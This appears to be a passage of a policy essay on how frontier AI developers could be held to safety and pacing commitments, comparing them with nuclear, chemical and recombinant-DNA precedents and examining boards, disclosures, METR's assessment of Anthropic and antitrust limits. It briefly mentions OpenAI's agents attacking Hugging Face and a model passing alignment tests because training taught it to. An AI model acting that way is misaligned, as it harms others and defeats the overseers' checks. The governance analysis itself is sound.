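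Even so, the institute found a badly run member, put it under growing pressure and helped remove the people in charge, which Responsible Care never did in its first decade.

### The scientists who stopped

Neither of these programmes asked members to stop their main work. Biologists asked this of one another in the 1970s, after learning to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

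As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause. It lasted about seven months, until some 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

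The pause was much longer than the two weeks and eleven days for which OpenAI stopped training in 2026, but it was easier to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and some of the technique's inventors were among those calling for the pause. A scientist who broke it would have had trouble publishing the result, the main reward for the work. Most of the researchers worked at universities and public institutes and had no customers or investors to satisfy.

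The technique already offered some prospect of profit. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and both inventors had signed the letter. But waiting seven months did not put the patent at risk, and Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

Compliance became harder once scientists were racing to make a valuable product. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to copy the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. This did no known harm, but it happened only two years after Asilomar, under rules that the researchers' own profession had helped write.

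### Which of these conditions do AI developers meet?

Promises held best when there were few members, one member's failure hurt the others, others could see a breach, and an outsider could punish the members.

| | Responsible Care before certification | Nuclear institute | DNA pause | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can others see a breach? | Emissions yes, effort no | Yes, through inspections | Mostly, through publications | Launches yes, internal work rarely |
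| Do members share the cost of a failure? | Through reputation | Through reputation, insurance and liability | Through the threat of strict rules | Partly, through reputation |
| Are there few members? | No, 130 to 160 companies | Yes, 26 utilities | Yes, a small field | Yes |
| Can an outsider punish them? | Not for breaking the codes | Yes, by closing a plant | Yes, by withholding grants | Weakly, through fines and lawsuits |

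Frontier developers' clearest advantage is that there are few of them. But a new AI developer could stay outside any agreement, because it doesn't need federal permission to build a model. The institute knew who its members would be because no utility can build a reactor without that permission.

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, its rivals also faced calls to slow down. But AI developers have no common insurer that sets premiums by safety grade, and California sued only OpenAI. A developer may even gain customers when a rival has an accident.

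AI developers have competed for customers from the start, and this is their biggest difference from nuclear utilities. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility that shut a plant for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. When electricity markets began to open up in the 1990s, the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that competition might lead utilities to cut spending enough to harm safety.

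Good safety practice also helped utilities' profits, because a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown. Holding back a model does not help a developer's profits in this way. The institute's mission covered reliability as well as safety, and it taught utilities to run their plants better rather than to build fewer. Its methods therefore look more useful for improving AI companies' security and testing than for pacing.

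Secrecy would make even that harder. The nuclear institute relied on inspectors from other utilities, which had little to hide from one another. When the National Commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, the government's drilling regulator warned that oil companies might not want to reveal their technology to competitors. AI companies have at least as much reason to worry. Anthropic would be very unlikely to let Google's engineers study its training methods for two weeks, so AI developers would need inspectors who did not work for a rival.

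AI developers should be able to afford a similar institute. The nuclear institute had about 400 staff, paid industry salaries and had a budget of $99 million in 2010, roughly what Anthropic earned in half a day in the third quarter of 2026. Deciding what to grade is harder, because AI developers still disagree about how to measure what a new model can do, whereas nuclear inspectors could study the same few reactor designs for decades.

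Companies would also have to lose something by leaving. A utility that left the institute would probably have lost its insurance, but an AI developer that withdrew from the Seoul commitments could keep selling its models as long as it followed the law.

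## Which ways of binding a developer have worked so far?

The nuclear institute could rely on an insurer and a regulator able to close a plant. Where no statute applies, AI developers face weaker pressures. As far as the public record shows, no pledge, board, staff protest, investor filing or outside assessor has stopped a release that a frontier developer's management wanted to make. Some of these pressures have changed what companies disclosed or signed.

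| Mechanism | Who can see a breach | Who can change the rule | What a breach costs | Evidence from real decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge or safety framework | Anyone, for launches; mostly staff, for internal use | The company | Reputation | OpenAI slowed work on Astra; xAI released a model above its own honesty limit |
| Board or trust | Directors, if managers inform them | Directors, founders or shareholders | Managers may lose their jobs | No known veto of a release |
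| Staff pressure | Staff | Usually no written rule | Departures and bad publicity | OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract |
| Disclosure to investors | Investors and regulators | Congress and the securities regulator | Lawsuits and penalties | Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold, which did not require a hold |
| Outside assessment | The assessor, within the access it gets | The company and the assessor, by agreement | Public criticism | METR disputed a risk report; Anthropic launched its next model four days later |

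The one clear success, the Astra slowdown, came from a pledge. OpenAI had written the pledge before it had the model, and had stated a consequence in it. The pledge was also fairly easy to follow, because the halt lasted only until OpenAI had specified safeguards.

### Boards and trusts

In November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI used a board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board.

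That dispute was not about a particular model. But one of the three, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter, which would mean it had no chance to veto the release beforehand.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's thresholds would allow it. This is a substantial formal power, although nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the business at the time. The committee is not publicly known to have used it, including in the holds of 2026. Perhaps managers dropped some plans because they expected the committee to object, but outsiders would need its minutes to find out.

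The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, is meant to fill a gap in company law. Anthropic explains that being a public benefit corporation "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable" to anyone except shareholders. The trust's five members have used their power, for example to appoint Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board in 2025.

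Choosing directors gives Anthropic's trust a slow way to influence a release. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it would run the company only once enough founders had left. He thinks it looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The trust had an obvious occasion to object in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, but no objection became public.

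### When staff object

Developers can't easily replace their best researchers, so staff should have more influence than most outsiders. OpenAI's staff used that influence in 2023, but to restore a chief executive whom the board had removed. In March 2026, pressure from staff and customers helped get OpenAI's Pentagon contract amended, while a larger protest at Google failed.

Two resignations in autumn 2026 drew wide attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

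Neither departure is known to have changed a release decision. OpenAI had already cancelled GPT-6.1 by the time news of Robinson's exit spread, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The resignations may have mattered more by raising public concern. But people who leave can no longer see new test results or argue about them in meetings. In October, Yoshua Bengio advised people who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. Following that advice would therefore weaken one check inside the companies, even if it made recruitment harder.

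In November, Axios reported doubts about whether the best internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI were safe to release. Those doubts came much closer to a release decision.

But many staff own shares, and a successful launch makes those shares more valuable. That doesn't stop people from objecting, as the resignations show, but it is a reason not to treat employees as a neutral safety board.

### What a company must tell investors

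A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe the risks in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors can sue if it leaves out or misstates something important. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

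The law requires a company to tell investors if its product might be catastrophic, but doesn't require it to reduce that risk. After disclosing the risk, the company can still sell the product and its shares.

Even so, the legal risk seems to have made Anthropic more precise. It first told investors in a filing that no current model exceeded its threshold for automating AI research, then within fifteen days told them that it had met the threshold. METR finished its work inside the company three days after the first of these filings and published its findings five days before the last. Anthropic may have changed its statement because it was risky to leave a reassuring sentence in place when an assessor was about to publish evidence against it, although the SEC also reviews filings and can ask for corrections.

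In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, the company adopted its 14-day wait and postponed pretraining on its own, so it did more on pacing than it had led investors to expect.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic's conditions for independence include that evaluators own no shares in the company they examine.

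METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims before, with less access. In May, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much about risk. METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It published its original review alongside a second version that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

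The new assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the assessors neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models.

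They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. For the first question, they compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They had scores for unreleased models and the dates when most staff got access to those models, so they could see progress that outsiders miss when they only watch launches.

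| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With every developer's models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty, so the range in the second row is wider. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

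The overall judgement also draws on evidence METR could not publish, and the team was not unanimous. The judgement applies to "well-specified tasks", roughly those a computer can grade. Progress on open-ended work could be slower.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

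In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This can be consistent with overall progress only doubling. In Anthropic's own example of doubled progress, the yearly gain rises from 9-fold to 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to provide a 27-fold gain instead of a 3-fold one, which is three years of normal improvement in one. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' time, and that new ideas get harder to find. She estimates that researchers might need to work about ten times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

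### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered. It did, because Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

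Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason for them, that the details could help other developers go faster, is serious. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets, and an outsider can't tell which purpose any given redaction served.

Deeper access seems to have brought heavier censorship. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but redacted nothing. For the later assessment, METR saw far more but could publish a much smaller share of it. One remedy would be to let someone else entitled to see confidential information read the full version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating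 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for this purpose.

Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. The check would have been especially useful because this division was one of the measures of pace that Anthropic proposed in September.

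METR has potential conflicts of interest of its own. One team member had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, so an assessor can depend on a company even if it takes no money from it.

The public still learned something from the assessment that it would not otherwise have known. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall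 understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The correction to the August report came in November. By then Anthropic had newer models, and METR had no power to delay any of them.

### The body that Hassabis proposed

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a permanent assessor for the whole industry, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

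Axios reports that rivals Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called the plan "excellent". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that by mid-September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, in talks that had begun before that month's alarm about AI. There is no public sign yet that the talks have affected a release.

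In its first stage, when reviews would be voluntary, Hassabis's plan would bind developers less than FINRA binds brokerage firms. American law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, so they have to accept its inspections. A developer could fail a review and launch anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the problems testers find.

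A shared body that every large developer paid for under federal oversight would still improve on METR's position at Anthropic, because no single company could end its work by withdrawing access. It could also run the same tests on every developer's models.

Musk suggested that the companies test one another's models instead, including those of three or four Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, as Felstead describes, but each tested only models the other had already released. A rival testing a model before launch would have a useful incentive to find problems, but also an incentive to delay the release.

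### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic promises to delay in some circumstances if its competitors are careful, but no competitor has made a matching promise. A true conditional commitment would bind at least two companies on the same terms. It would need a trigger, a shared measure, a way to verify compliance, and a way to exit.

Halden, the invented developer, could make one with an equally imaginary rival, Tarn, to cover the thirty days of outside testing.

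| Part | What Halden and Tarn would promise |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A finished model scores above 60 per cent on a secret biology test |
| Shared measure | The same assessor gives both companies' models the same test, with the same tools and with refusals switched off as far as possible |
| Verification | The assessor starts the thirty-day clock and checks usage logs for any earlier access by customers, including "previews" |
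| Exit | The thirty days end, or the assessor confirms that the other company broke the agreement and three more days pass |

Halden's model scores 68 per cent, which starts the thirty-day period. On day ten Tarn launches a similar model. If the assessor reports that Tarn's model scored only 55 per cent, or that it had already completed its own thirty days, Halden has to wait another twenty days. If the assessor instead confirms on day eleven that Tarn skipped the testing, Halden may launch on day fourteen after publishing its reason. Halden then has no need to redefine "release" or quietly edit its rule.

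This arrangement works best if both companies would rather wait. In the assurance game, Halden waits only if it thinks the chance that Tarn will wait is above two thirds. If the assessor's access raises that estimate to 90 per cent, Halden's average payoff is 2.7 from waiting and 2.35 from releasing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company would also have to put down a deposit worth more than 2, the gain from launching alone, and lose it if it broke the agreement.

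The exit clause is the hardest part to write. Suppose a third company that signed nothing publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model on day fifteen. If Halden may then leave, any careless outsider can end the agreement. If Halden must stay, it loses customers while the public gets little protection. A compromise, modelled on OpenAI's clause about rivals, would let Halden shorten its testing if it stayed more careful than the outsider.

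Vague triggers can also weaken a commitment. OpenAI's charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for helping a rival instead of competing with it. Felstead objects that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or when one is close enough to success.

Cotra's broader worry about plans to verify pacing, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to prove or disprove, and that a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. A first agreement should therefore cover something an assessor can count, such as days of testing. A promise to release only "safe" models would be hard to assess because people could dispute what counts as safe.

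### Where competition law gets in the way

Halden and Tarn might be breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Section 1 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Safety is not obviously a benefit to competition, so a safety agreement could fail even this more lenient test.

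Felstead applies the law to four versions of a coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause when a model fails a test | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each company signs separately with one auditor, and a failure by one model can pause the others | Uncertain |
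| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

The commitment between Halden and Tarn is a pausing agreement. They could reduce the antitrust risk by each signing only with the assessor, but a court might still treat the separate contracts as one plan to hold back products. An independent assessor and objective tests would help them argue for the rule of reason, a more lenient standard. A standards body like the one Hassabis proposed might also help, because Congress has applied the rule of reason to organisations that develop technical standards. Felstead leaves open whether an auditor that can pause releases would count as such an organisation.

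An agreement to use the same tests would probably be easier to defend under competition law than an agreement on when to launch, because each company could still decide what to sell, but it would also bind them less. Any company may hold back its own model without consulting the others, so competition law does not excuse a developer that breaks a promise it made alone.

The companies could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. A favourable answer would remove the most obvious threat, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private customers, who can also bring competition cases.
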